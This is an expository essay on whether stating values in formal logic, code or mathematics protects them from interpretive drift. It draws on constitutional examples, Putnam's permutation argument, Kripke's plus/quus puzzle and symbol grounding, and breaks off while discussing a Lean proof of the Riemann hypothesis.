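# Whether stating values in logic, code or mathematics keeps their meaning from drifting

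## What drifts in a stored statement of values, and what a formal encoding holds fixed

Constitutions, monastic rules, charitable trusts and company charters are all meant to bind people their authors will never meet. Keeping the words of such a text is easier than keeping its meaning, since copying with error correction can preserve every character. Interpretive drift is a change over time in what readers take a stored text to require, although its characters stay the same.

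One proposed remedy is to replace ordinary prose with a formal encoding, a statement in a language with exact rules for what counts as a sentence and what follows from it. Logic and program code are such languages, and so is the mathematics of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Rules of inference do not shift with everyday usage the way words do, but whether values written under those rules stay equally fixed depends on which part of the text has drifted.

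Article IV of the US Constitution requires the federal government to protect each state from invasion and, when the state's legislature or executive asks for help, from "domestic Violence" (Justia, *Guarantee of Republican Form of Government*). In *The Fixation Thesis*, Solum (2015) says the phrase originally meant roughly "violence that is internal to a state", such as an insurrection. Americans now use the phrase almost exclusively for violence within a family.

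Card (2025) measured the shift in *Meaning Variation and Data Quality*. Card hid the phrase in sentences from 1760 to 1800 and in modern ones, used a language model to find the ten most likely replacements each time, and compared the two tallies. The most common replacements included "invasion" and "insurrection" in the older sentences, and "abuse", "rape" and "assault" in the modern ones. The distance between the tallies was 0.91 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), compared with an average of 0.62 for all the terms in the Constitution. Nineteen of the twenty most stable terms were numbers or words for dates and periods. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to write values in mathematics. But the method mostly detects a word's dominant sense in each period, and a number can keep its sense while the thing it measures changes.

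Some of Solum's critics point out that readers are unlikely to misread Article IV, because its mention of invasion makes the meaning clear. Solum answers with the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments. He assumes, for the sake of argument, John Stinneford's account of the history, on which "unusual" in the late eighteenth century meant contrary to long usage. A modern reader takes it to mean rare. If a cruel punishment is new and widespread, the old reading forbids it and the modern one allows it. If it has an unbroken history but courts now seldom impose it, the old reading allows it and the modern one forbids it. The modern reader finds the sentence perfectly clear, and nothing in it shows that the meaning has changed.

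Solum denies that the Constitution's meaning has changed in either case. He holds that words change meaning over time, but a particular piece of writing keeps the meaning it had when it was written, just as "deer" in a thirteenth-century letter still means any four-legged mammal. He also separates linguistic meaning from legal effect. One critic imagined courts stretching the domestic violence clause by stages from insurrection to gang warfare, then street crime, then assaults on spouses. For Solum, that history would show the legal effect changing while the linguistic meaning stayed the same. He may well be right, but this helps little if someone wants a text to guide conduct in four hundred years, because a text guides conduct only through its readers, and they can lose the old meaning without knowing it.

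### Four kinds of change

"Domestic violence" is a case of sense drift, in which a word or phrase comes to mean something else.

In criteria drift, a word keeps roughly its dictionary sense while the accepted tests for applying it change. "Privacy" in American court opinions looks like an example. *Coupled Usage-Sense Processes* (2026) tracked the language around the word decade by decade. That language moved from privacy as a direct personal wrong to the legal scholar William Prosser's classification of privacy torts, and then to the "expectation of privacy" language that followed the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in *Katz v. United States*. A judge from the start of that period would still have recognised the word at the end, but what a litigant needed to show had changed. The evidence is ambiguous, because the same pattern could appear if courts had begun to hear more cases about police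 searches and fewer private lawsuits.

Category drift happens when the world changes and a text's categories no longer fit it. For example, a rule that sets different duties towards the living and the dead worked well enough until ventilators could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped working. The words "living" and "dead" had kept their meanings, but they were not enough to classify such a patient.

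The last kind is purpose drift, where a rule applies exactly as before but no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a town's charter requires the council to nail its decisions to the church door. Everyone still knows which door it is, and the clerk still nails up the paper, but nobody walks past to read it.

### One rule in symbols

A toy rule will show where each of these changes can get into a formal encoding: for every action a and person x, if a harms x and x has not consented, a is forbidden. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and", "or", "if" and "not", it becomes

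∀a ∀x ((Action(a) ∧ Person(x) ∧ Harms(a, x) ∧ ¬Consented(x, a)) → Forbidden(a))

The signs ∀, ∧, ¬ and → stand for "for every", "and", "not" and "if … then". The last three have the same meaning wherever they occur; an if-then sentence, for instance, is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. The five capitalised words are primitive predicates, which are symbols for a property or relation that the encoding uses but does not define. A logician could replace "Harms" with "Q7" throughout without affecting any deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* lists such symbols among the "nonlogical constants" and gives "primitives" as an older name.

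Primitive predicates get their content from an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, and so makes each sentence true or false. The set of things a predicate applies to is its extension. For a relation such as Harms, the extension is a set of pairs.

Take a world with two people, Ann and Bob, and three actions: an operation on Ann, a theft from Bob and an insult to Bob. Let Harms hold of the operation and Ann, and of the theft and Bob. Let only Ann have consented, to the operation, and let Forbidden apply only to the theft. The rule that harming someone without their consent is forbidden is true in this world. Suppose a later generation counts insults as harm, so that Harms also holds of the insult and Bob. The rule is then false unless Forbidden also applies to the insult, so it prohibits one more act even though its text has not changed.

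Even "for every" can change meaning, because an interpretation also supplies the domain, the collection of objects over which "every" ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups ∀ with the nonlogical symbols for this reason. Readers who leave foreigners out of the domain narrow the rule without reinterpreting any predicate. Storing the interpretation next to the formula does not solve the problem if the interpretation only lists the objects. The encyclopedia's example is the class of pigeons in a man's loft today, which does not include the birds that will replace them tomorrow. A list of everyone alive when the drafters signed would go out of date in the same way, so the drafters have to describe in words who counts.

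Often nobody writes down what the symbols in a formal encoding stand for. *Humans' View of Semantics*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes how a designer builds a knowledge base, a store of formal statements from which a computer draws conclusions. The designer chooses a domain and mentally links names to individuals and predicates to relations before entering anything into the computer. The textbook's example is the wiring of a house. Given a rule that a light is lit if it is live and not faulty, plus facts about switches and wires, the computer can work out which lights are on without access to what "lit" means. Designers who do record what their symbols stand for often do so in natural language, so a formal encoding tends to come with a prose glossary that is as exposed to drift as Article IV.

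### What the notation does settle

Formal encoding still holds much of a statement fixed. The grammar of a formal language determines mechanically which strings are sentences, and it rules out double readings. "Members must help orphans and widows without means" leaves open whether a rich orphan qualifies. Anyone encoding that sentence has to choose where the brackets go, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves that each formula then breaks down into its parts in exactly one way. Encoding the toy rule requires a similar choice, because the English "x has not consented" doesn't specify to what. Consented(x, a) means consent to this particular action, whereas Consented(x) would let a single general consent cover everything.

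The valid inferences stay fixed too. An argument is valid when no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Suppose that t is an action, Bob is a person, t harms Bob and Bob has not consented to t. Together with the toy rule, these premises entail that t is forbidden, whatever "Harms" stands for. If the use of the word later changes, the premise about harm may become false or true, but the conclusion still follows from the premises. Which inferences are valid depends on the logic chosen. Classical logic allows the step from "not not A" to "A" and intuitionistic logic does not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so careful drafters would store their rules of inference along with their rule about harm.

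A defined term is fixed relative to the undefined terms it rests on. If the drafters add that a "wrongs" x exactly when a harms x and x has not consented to a, then nobody can change the extension of "wrongs" without changing the extension of "harms" or "consented". In arithmetic, plus and zero determine minus in the same way, because −a is whatever gives zero when added to a. But a chain of definitions has to begin with undefined terms. The geometer Moritz Pasch insisted in 1882 that the axioms of geometry give relations between concepts such as "point" and "line" without giving the meaning of either, and later logicians proved how much such axioms leave open.

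Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, show the same division in a working regulation. An EU rule caps a professional driver's daily driving at nine hours, or ten hours on no more than two occasions in a week. They wrote it in Gallina, a formal language whose companion software can check proofs about programs. Their version takes a list of driving times and checks that, if the list is a proper weekly record, no entry exceeds 10 and at most two exceed 9. This fits in two lines and has one reading, but it relies on helper functions that the paper names without defining, including the test for a proper weekly record. Whoever writes that test must decide whether a drive that starts on Sunday and ends on Monday belongs to the old week or the new one, because the prose rule does not settle this. Somebody must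 also define "driving time" in terms of things a device can record, such as speed or the presence of a driver's card.

### Two claims to test

Examples like these suggest the first claim to test, that formalisation only moves drift into the primitive predicates, where it continues as before. A case would count against this claim if formalisation reduced drift overall, perhaps because the remaining primitives were few, or were as steady as Card's numbers. A case would also count against it if the meaning changed through the domain, the software that runs the encoding, or a purpose that none of the predicates mentions, rather than through the predicates themselves.

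The second claim is that formal encodings still fail, but their failures are easier to see than those of prose, and more abrupt and severe when conditions leave the range the encoding assumed. Guintchev and colleagues give the example of EU law, which defines a week as running from 00.00 on Monday to 24.00 on Sunday. If timekeepers removed the last second of a Sunday to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation, the moment 24:00:00 would not exist that day. A program that followed the definition to the letter might then let the week run for 14 days, while a judge would hardly notice the missing second. Contradictions do more damage. A prose charter can work for centuries with two clauses that clash, because its readers don't let the clash affect how they apply the rest. In classical logic, however, every sentence follows from a contradiction, including both the sentence that a given act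 is forbidden and the sentence that it is not.

A failure is legible if an inspector can notice it and trace it to a particular symbol, line or assumption. A fault in a formal rule can be easy to trace but hard to notice. If the toy rule condemns an innocent act, an inspector has only five predicates, one domain and the structure of a single line to check. But nothing in the formula shows that a check is needed, because it gives verdicts in the same way after the meaning of "Harms" has widened. Guintchev and colleagues also stress that most citizens and officials cannot read Gallina, so a fault that is plain to a specialist may be invisible to most of the people the rule governs.

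The relevant facts in each case are therefore what changed, who noticed, how long it took, and whether anyone could trace the fault to a specific line. An error that surfaces within hours and leads an engineer to one bad assumption supports the second claim. A formula that keeps producing wrong answers for years, while people trust it because it is formal, counts heavily against that claim. Prose sets a low standard for detecting drift, since Stinneford published his account of "unusual" in 2008, more than two centuries after the Eighth Amendment took effect.

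### Mistranslation and later drift

Some faults that look like drift were in the encoding from the start. Software can check a proof that a program matches its formal specification, but no mathematics can show that the specification matches what its authors intended, as Guintchev and colleagues point out. Suppose an unconscious patient needs surgery. The incision harms her and she has not consented to it, so the toy rule forbids the operation. If the drafters would have rejected that result on the day they wrote the rule, they mistranslated their own values, even if no such case arises for eighty years. The insult to Bob is a case of drift if the drafters did not count insults as harm but their great-grandchildren do, because the encoding was faithful and its interpretation changed later.

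Mistranslations are not evidence about where drift goes, although they do bear on how abruptly and visibly formal encodings fail. In year eighty, a mistranslation and drift can look identical. For some cases there may be no fact about which it was, because the drafters had no view on a situation they could not have pictured. Drafters can make the two easier to tell apart by storing a set of worked cases, with their own verdicts, beside the formula. If the formula, read as the drafters read it, gives a different verdict from theirs on a stored case, they mistranslated. If the two verdicts agreed then but readers now get a different answer from the same formula, something has drifted since.

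## Why axioms alone do not settle what their symbols refer to

No list of axioms, however long, would leave only one thing that a primitive predicate such as "harm" could mean. Drafters who worry about their primitive predicates can still try writing more axioms. A reader learns little about harm from one rule that contains the word, but might learn a great deal from two hundred (for example, that theft harms the owner, that a broken bone is a harm, and that nobody can harm a stone).

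### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters using other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. A symbol's grounding is whatever connects it to the things it stands for, other than its links to further symbols. A list of axioms, like the dictionary, supplies only links between symbols, so it does not ground the symbols it contains.

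Harnad gives two versions of the story. In the easier one, the learner already speaks another language. The task is then hard but possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this position. Harnad attributes their success to their first language and their experience of the world, which let them guess what an ancient people was likely to write about. In the other version, the learner has no first language, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible even with all of Chinese literature available.

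"Impossible" now looks too strong as a description of performance, because language models have learned to write good Chinese largely from text. Whether their symbols are grounded is a separate question, and perhaps one of degree. In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) replace the yes-or-no question with a set of graded checks. They consider text-trained models partly grounded, and better grounded for linguistic tasks than for tasks in the physical world.

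Someone who reads a formal charter four centuries from now faces a milder version of this problem. She has a language, a body and experience of being hurt by someone, so she can make sense of a predicate whose glossary entry is "harm". But her idea of harm comes from her own century, and she cannot tell from the axioms whether the drafters shared it.

Harnad's remedy is to tie the most basic symbols to the senses. On his account, people form internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the eye or ear, and use them to judge how alike two things look or sound. They also learn filters that keep only the features that reliably distinguish a horse, for example, from things they might mistake for one. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and other symbols can be defined by combining them. If "horse" and "stripes" have their sensory filters, "zebra" can be defined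 as a horse with stripes, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that definition.

Harnad's account works for horses, but it is much less clear that it works for the words in a statement of values. A learned filter can pick out a bruise by sight but not a breach of confidence, and a willing patient's nod can look exactly like a frightened patient's. Harnad holds that the rest of the language can be defined from the elementary names, but he does not attempt a definition for anything like "consent". He also describes the learned filters as provisional, because they separate a category from the alternatives the learner has met so far. A filter that reliably separated the living from the dead before ventilators might be useless afterwards.

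### Swapping three people

The dictionary is an analogy, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had a proof that applies directly to a list of axioms, though he developed it for a different purpose.

Take a village of three people. A surgeon has cut Ann open with her agreement, a thief has robbed Bob, and nobody has done anything to Carol. The village charter has two primitive predicates, Harmed and Consented, and it uses them to define a third, Protected. It contains four axioms:

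1. A person is Protected exactly when that person is Harmed and not Consented.
2. Everyone who is Consented is also Harmed (consent here means consent to a harm).
3. Exactly one person is Protected.
4. Bob is Harmed and not Consented.

On the intended interpretation, all four are true and the charter protects Bob. We can then reinterpret every symbol by replacing Ann with Bob, Bob with Carol and Carol with Ann. A predicate that applied to Ann now applies to Bob, and a name that referred to Bob now refers to Carol.

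| Symbol | Intended interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Ann, Bob | Bob, Carol |
| Consented | Ann | Bob |
| Protected | Bob | Carol |
| the name "Bob" | Bob | Carol |

Every axiom is still true. Carol is the only person who is Harmed and not Consented, so she is Protected, as the first and third axioms require. Bob, the only person who is Consented, is also Harmed. The name "Bob" now refers to Carol, so the fourth axiom is about her, and it is true of her. Yet the charter protects a woman nobody has touched and classes the victim of the theft as having agreed to it.

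The same construction works for any interpretation, not just the village, and any one-to-one mapping of its domain onto itself. An object's image is the object the mapping sends it to. In the new interpretation, each name refers to the image of its old referent, and each predicate applies to the images of exactly the things it used to apply to. Likewise, a relation such as Harms holds between the images of two objects exactly when it used to hold between the objects themselves. The claim is that a formula holds of some objects under the old interpretation exactly when it holds of their images under the new one.

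The simplest formulas, those with a single predicate, keep their truth values because the new interpretation was built that way. Formulas built from these with "and", "or", "if" or "not" also keep theirs, because whether a compound holds depends only on whether its parts do. To check a formula with "every" or "some", such as "every person is F", one goes through the domain. The mapping leaves nobody out and counts nobody twice, so under the new interpretation the check produces the same results, attached to different people. Every sentence is built in finitely many such steps, so it keeps its truth value.

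Logicians call two interpretations that match in this way isomorphic. A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, states the theorem that any theory with a non-trivial model has several distinct isomorphic models. "Non-trivial" excludes cases where a swap would change nothing. If all three villagers were Harmed, for example, swapping them would not change the extension of Harmed. A model is non-trivial if some predicate applies to some objects in its domain and not to others, as any useful predicate in a statement of values will. Button also shows that the proof needs very little set theory, so anyone who accepts ordinary mathematics already accepts the mathematics behind it.

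Adding more axioms does not help. Suppose the villagers add that anyone who is Robbed is Harmed. Robbed used to apply to Bob, so after the swap it applies to Carol, who is also Harmed after the swap, and the new axiom is true. Suppose they add that Carol is not Harmed. The name "Carol" now refers to Ann, who is not Harmed after the swap, so this is true as well. They could define robbery in terms of property, property in terms of law and law in terms of the movements of particles, and the swap would reinterpret each new predicate along with the rest. As Button notes, no sentence in the language is true under one interpretation and false under the other. Harnad makes the same objection to programmers who patch a system with further symbolic rules, and compares this to taking a few more turns round the dictionary.

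A careful drafter might want the charter to be true both in the actual village and in one where the thief had robbed Ann instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) describes a version of the argument that Putnam made for such cases. It reinterprets "cat" and "mat" so that they apply to cherries and trees in the actual world, but may apply to other things in other possible circumstances. With the right choices, "A cat is on a mat" has the same truth value under both readings in every possible circumstance. So even a complete account of when each sentence would be true does not settle what its words refer to.

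PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that "cat" might mean cherries, and that he blamed this conclusion on metaphysical realism, roughly the view that truth is a matter of words corresponding to a world that exists independently of what anyone thinks. Someone drafting a charter doesn't need to decide whether he was right about realism, because only the theorem matters for a charter, and nobody disputes it.

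### Why arithmetic can live with this

The same swap is harmless when applied to numbers. Suppose each numeral refers to twice its usual number, so that "1" refers to 2, "2" refers to 4, and so on through the even numbers. "1 + 1 = 2" then means that 2 plus 2 is 4, which is true. "2 × 3 = 6" is about 4, 6 and 12, and it is true if "×" now means multiplying and then halving. Every theorem remains true, because arithmetic is about the pattern that the numbers form, and the even numbers form the same pattern.

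Axioms can determine the pattern of the natural numbers. The usual axioms for arithmetic start with zero and give each number a successor, the number that comes next. Zero is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. By the axiom of induction, every collection that contains zero and the successor of each of its members contains all the numbers. This excludes anything that cannot be reached from zero by repeatedly taking successors. Stating induction in full requires second-order logic, in which "every" can range over collections of objects as well as the objects themselves.

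In 1888 the mathematician Richard Dedekind proved that any two structures satisfying these axioms are isomorphic. His proof pairs the zero of one structure with the zero of the other, then the successor of each zero, and so on. Induction guarantees that the pairing reaches every element of both structures. Logicians call a set of axioms categorical when all its models are isomorphic.

First-order axioms are weaker than second-order ones because their induction covers only collections that some formula describes. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* notes, a first-order theory rich enough for arithmetic has models that are not isomorphic to one another. Some models contain extra "numbers" that counting from zero never reaches.

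So meaning isn't entirely secure even in mathematics. A sceptic can ask what makes "every collection" in the second-order axiom mean every collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from set theory. The first-order axioms of set theory prove that there are too many real numbers to list, but if those axioms are consistent, they also have a model whose objects are all integers, which can be listed. Either "too many to list" means something else in that model, or, as Putnam and others concluded, first-order axioms cannot settle what "set" means. People who formalise mathematics also have to check that a definition captures the notion they had in mind. But these are difficulties in identifying the right pattern, and a mathematician who has identified it needs nothing more.

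A statement of values needs more than axioms to fix what its symbols refer to. The drafters could make the village charter categorical, even in first-order logic, by adding that there are exactly three people and stating whether each is Harmed and whether each is Consented. All its models would then be isomorphic, which is the most that axioms can achieve, but one of them would still give Carol the protection that the drafters meant for Bob.

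### Causes, natural kinds and "just more theory"

Most people who hear the swapped village example want to object that "harmed" is connected with people like Bob. Villagers learned the word from thefts and broken bones, not from Carol's uneventful life. Causal theories of reference build on this objection. They hold that what a word refers to depends at least partly on how its use is causally connected to things in the world.

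Putnam himself did much to make this idea respectable. In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) argued that two people could be in exactly the same psychological state and still be talking about different things. In his best-known example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants use "water" to refer to that liquid, while people on Earth use it to refer to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry.

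Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke also explained how reference could pass from one generation to the next. Somebody names a thing, and later speakers intend to use the name for whatever earlier speakers used it for. But Putnam (1980) pointed out in *Models and Reality* that this assumes the people at the naming could already single the thing out. Other philosophers tried to explain how they could by saying that a term refers to the main source of the beliefs people express with it. Putnam objected that textbooks may well be the main source of most people's beliefs about electrons.

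On a causal theory, "harm" in an old charter would go on referring to whatever the drafters were in contact with, even if every living reader had forgotten what that was. This is close to Solum's view of old texts, and like that view it does not help readers who have lost the old meaning. Reference can also change along the causal chain. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but European travellers misunderstood what they had heard and applied the name to the island. Its reference changed even though they meant to use it as others did.

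Putnam's own, more radical objection was that stating any proposed constraint on reference adds "just more theory", and all theory is open to reinterpretation. Suppose the villagers write the causal theory into their charter, as an axiom that "Harmed" applies to people in the condition that caused the drafters to use the word. The axiom adds a new predicate, "caused", which the swap reinterprets just as it did "Robbed". The axiom is then true even though "Harmed" still applies to Carol.

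Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this missed a simple distinction. A causal constraint requires that words stand in the right causal relation to the things they refer to, not that some sentence about causes come out true. Reinterpreting the word "caused" can make such a sentence true without changing what causes what. Lewis conceded that the sceptic can win a debate by querying every word of every answer, but the answer might still be correct.

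According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Resnick later identified the faulty step more exactly. Putnam needed to assume that any condition on an interpretation corresponds to some sentence in the theory, so that making all the sentences true would also meet all the conditions. But one condition is that the interpretation make every sentence of the theory true, and by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can express that condition about itself. The encyclopedia reports a consensus that Lewis and Resnick are right. Several philosophers, including Button, have defended versions of Putnam's reply, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether they succeed.

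This dispute matters less than it seems for someone storing a text. Putnam thinks writing the constraint down achieves nothing, and Lewis agrees that writing it down does not impose it. If causal connections fix what "harm" refers to, the drafters have to maintain those connections, perhaps through a court that decides real cases in every generation and trains its successors on them. A clause in the charter describing the connections will not restore them once they have lapsed.

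Lewis also thought causes were not the whole answer, and he preferred a constraint that comes from the things referred to. Most of the classes one could form are arbitrary. His example of a miscellaneous object is the sum of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few classes follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are more eligible for words to refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees, with fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge at the top and everyday classes such as cats and pencils lower down. For Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances choosing eligible referents against making what people say true.

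Lewis's constraint rules out the swapped village, a reading nobody would have adopted anyway. "Comes next after a harmed person in the order Ann, Bob, Carol" is an artificial property, and harm is a better candidate whenever it is available. But a drafter worries about whether "harm" will be read to include insults. Both ways of grouping events are reasonable, and it is hard to believe that one of them is the real boundary in nature. (A moral realist might believe it, and would have more reason to hope that the constraint could settle the question.) Lewis himself expected some indeterminacy to remain between rival interpretations that have much in common. So his constraint still leaves open readings that later generations might adopt.

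### Plus, quus and machines that break

So far, only the meanings of the predicates have changed, while those of logic and arithmetic have been held fixed. Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument that calls even those meanings into question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the book as a new reading of the later Wittgenstein, and Kripke presented the argument only as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke".

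Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic, in the version that Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives, asks how she knows the answer isn't 5. Perhaps by "+" she always meant a different function, quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines it:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

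Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it the case that she meant plus. She can reply that she was following a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But she learned "count" from a finite number of examples too, so the sceptic can reinterpret that word in a similar way.

She might instead appeal to her dispositions, since she would have said 125 if anybody had asked. Kripke makes two objections. First, some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so she has no disposition to give their sum, even though they have one. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, and if "+" meant whatever function her answers would follow, none of her answers could be wrong.

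Kripke argues that a machine cannot settle which function a person means by a symbol, which matters for anyone who wants to write values in code. A real machine is finite and handles only finitely many sums, so its behaviour fits many functions, just as a person's does. It can also malfunction, when a wire melts or a gear slips, and give answers that don't belong to the function it is supposed to compute. Nobody can tell from the machine alone which answers are malfunctions, because that depends on the program its designer intended it to follow. If the designer intended the gear to slip, the resulting answers are not malfunctions.

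The same problem arises in ordinary computers. An eight-bit register can hold numbers from 0 to 255, so if a program adds 200 and 100 in it, the count wraps round to 0 after 255 and the result is 44. This is a serious fault in a payroll program, but a programmer may have intended it in a program that computes checksums, short codes for detecting errors in a message. The electrical events are the same in both. If a village hands its charter to a computer to end arguments about meaning, it will still have to decide whether a surprising verdict is a real consequence of its rule or the result of a bug.

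Kripke's solution gives up on finding a fact about the individual. A community treats someone as meaning plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and corrects her when they don't. Wright (1984) argued that there is good reason to doubt this solution even if the sceptical argument succeeds. Drift is a more practical worry for a long-lived text. Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, asks whether the meanings of Robinson Crusoe's words might have slipped on his island without his noticing. A community can correct a member who strays, but if everyone's usage changes in the same way, the community has no more to check itself against than Crusoe had.

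Lewis's preference for natural properties helps with quus as it did with the swapped village, because addition is plainly the less contrived function. Nobody has ever adopted quus anyway. People who learn sums from a few dozen examples all continue in the same way, and anyone who didn't would soon be corrected. But people extend examples of harm in different ways. Worked cases stored beside a formula are a finite set of examples, like the sums below 57. If none of them involves an insult, they fit both the narrow and the wide reading of "harm", and both readings, unlike quus, have real supporters.

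### Grounding as something to measure

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) thinks people should treat symbol grounding as an empirical matter. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. Its text has not changed since it was written, but it has become useless. A short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable again, because both languages were already used to describe the same world. If the encyclopaedia had been random marks, a key that turned it into facts about the world would have to contain all those facts itself.

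Armstrong's earlier post *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* proposes that a variable inside an agent is a symbol for some feature of the world, within a given set of environments, if knowing the variable lets one predict the feature well across that set. In a laboratory, a thermostat's internal reading passes this test for temperature. It fails if the thermometer is left in the sun, whereas a person would have moved the thermometer into the shade. If the wire from the thermometer is replaced with another, the reading follows the current in the new wire, so in this wider range of environments "current" is a better description of what it measures than "temperature".

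The test does not distinguish between features that always occur together. Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on black cats and white dogs. Armstrong holds that, within those training images, there is no answer to whether its output means "cat" or "black". A white cat would separate the two. For the same reason, the test cannot refute Putnam. A record that lists Bob as Harmed predicts that a thief has robbed Bob, and it predicts equally well that Carol comes next after someone who has been robbed. These two facts always occur together, and Armstrong is content to treat such pairs as meaning the same. The test does detect failures that show up as errors in a new environment, and for anyone worried about drift, detecting those is more useful than telling such pairs apart.

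Applying this test to values takes some care, because the tester needs an independent way to tell whether the feature is present. A temperature reading can be checked against other thermometers, but harm can be checked only against people's judgements, and a symbol that closely tracks the drafters' judgements may track their great-grandchildren's poorly. Armstrong similarly says that before accusing an agent of not understanding a concept in unusual surroundings, one should check that the concept is well defined there. He is fairly optimistic that "good" is well defined for human behaviour, as long as humans remain much as they are. He also observes that the features people associate with a word can separate over time. For example, giving birth to live young is part of the present idea of a cat, but within a century most cats might come from artificial wombs.

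Quigley and Maynard apply their graded checks to the interpretations that logicians use. These interpretations score perfectly on composition, which is whether the meaning of a whole sentence follows systematically from its parts. They fail the check on whether the links between symbols and meanings arose because those links led to success in the world. A logician stipulates the links and is free to stipulate others, and the swap in the village required only that freedom.

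### What this leaves open

These arguments don't show that the meaning of a formal charter will drift. The swapped interpretation was available on the day the villagers adopted their charter and will remain available as long as the charter exists, whether or not anyone ever adopts it. English speakers have kept using "cat" for cats, even though the truth of their sentences is also compatible with their having used it for cherries all along. The theorem shows that the axioms don't prevent such a switch, but it doesn't show how fast or in what direction meanings change.

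The axioms do hinder some changes. The swap preserves every truth because it changes what all the symbols refer to at once, but drift usually begins with one word. Suppose the charter includes an axiom that every harm involves an injury or a loss. A generation that starts to count insults as harm must then either drop the axiom or stretch "injury" to cover hurt feelings, and somebody might notice either change. A richer set of axioms makes it harder for one predicate to drift alone, but it doesn't stop a group of predicates from drifting together. "Harm" may quite often widen this way, since people who talk about hurt feelings already use the language of injury.

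The permutation argument applies to prose as much as to logic. A charter in plain English is also a set of sentences, and the mapping that sends Bob to Carol works on those too, so the argument gives no reason to prefer prose. If either prose or logic holds its meaning better in practice, that must be because of how people use it. The English word "harm" has hundreds of millions of users who correct one another every day. This keeps its meaning steady from year to year, though the same users can shift it over a few generations. The predicate Harmed has a glossary entry and perhaps a few dozen specialists. They may well be slower to change their usage, but if they do, far fewer people are in a position to object.

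## Machine-checked mathematics in Lean

A formal encoding should keep its meaning most easily in pure mathematics, where the symbols never have to refer to anything outside mathematics. The swap that gave Bob's protection to Carol would do no harm here, because a mathematician needs only the right pattern. If meaning drifts even in mathematics, nobody should expect a formal charter to preserve it better.

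Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, with software that checks the proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013. He recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Microsoft, where he worked, used such tools to show that software had no bugs. Mathematicians have since built a shared Lean library called Mathlib, which has nearly two million lines, according to the Lean website.

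### What Lean checks and what people must read

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean checks proofs in two stages. A large program, the elaborator, translates what a person or an AI has typed, including any shortcuts, into a very simple language. A small program, the kernel, then checks each step of the result and rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

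A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. The name is only a label. The terms in the statement have definitions, which use further defined terms, and the chain ends in Lean's built-in rules and three axioms. One axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another supplies a member of any non-empty collection. The third lets mathematicians treat different things as the same when a chosen relation holds between them, as with 1/2 and 2/4. In the toy rule, somebody had to say which acts "Harms" applied to, but nothing in this chain needs that.

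Lean's kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what this check does not cover. A file can declare extra axioms that assume what it should have proved. It can contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or rely on other software for part of the checking. The statement may also not be the theorem that its title suggests. Software can search for extra axioms and missing proofs, but a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

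In a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, Lean users examined a file containing a theorem named RH, for Riemann hypothesis. One of them pointed out that the theorem was trivial and could not apply to Riemann's zeta function anyway. It required a symmetry between a function's values at s and at 1 − s, but the zeta function is 0 at −2 and about 1.202 at 3. The name "RH" was wrong, and Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

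### Seventeen million lines and one statement

The real hypothesis dates from 1859. The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another, and its zeros (the inputs at which it returns 0) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The statement it proves occupies a single line of Mathlib, which in ordinary notation reads:

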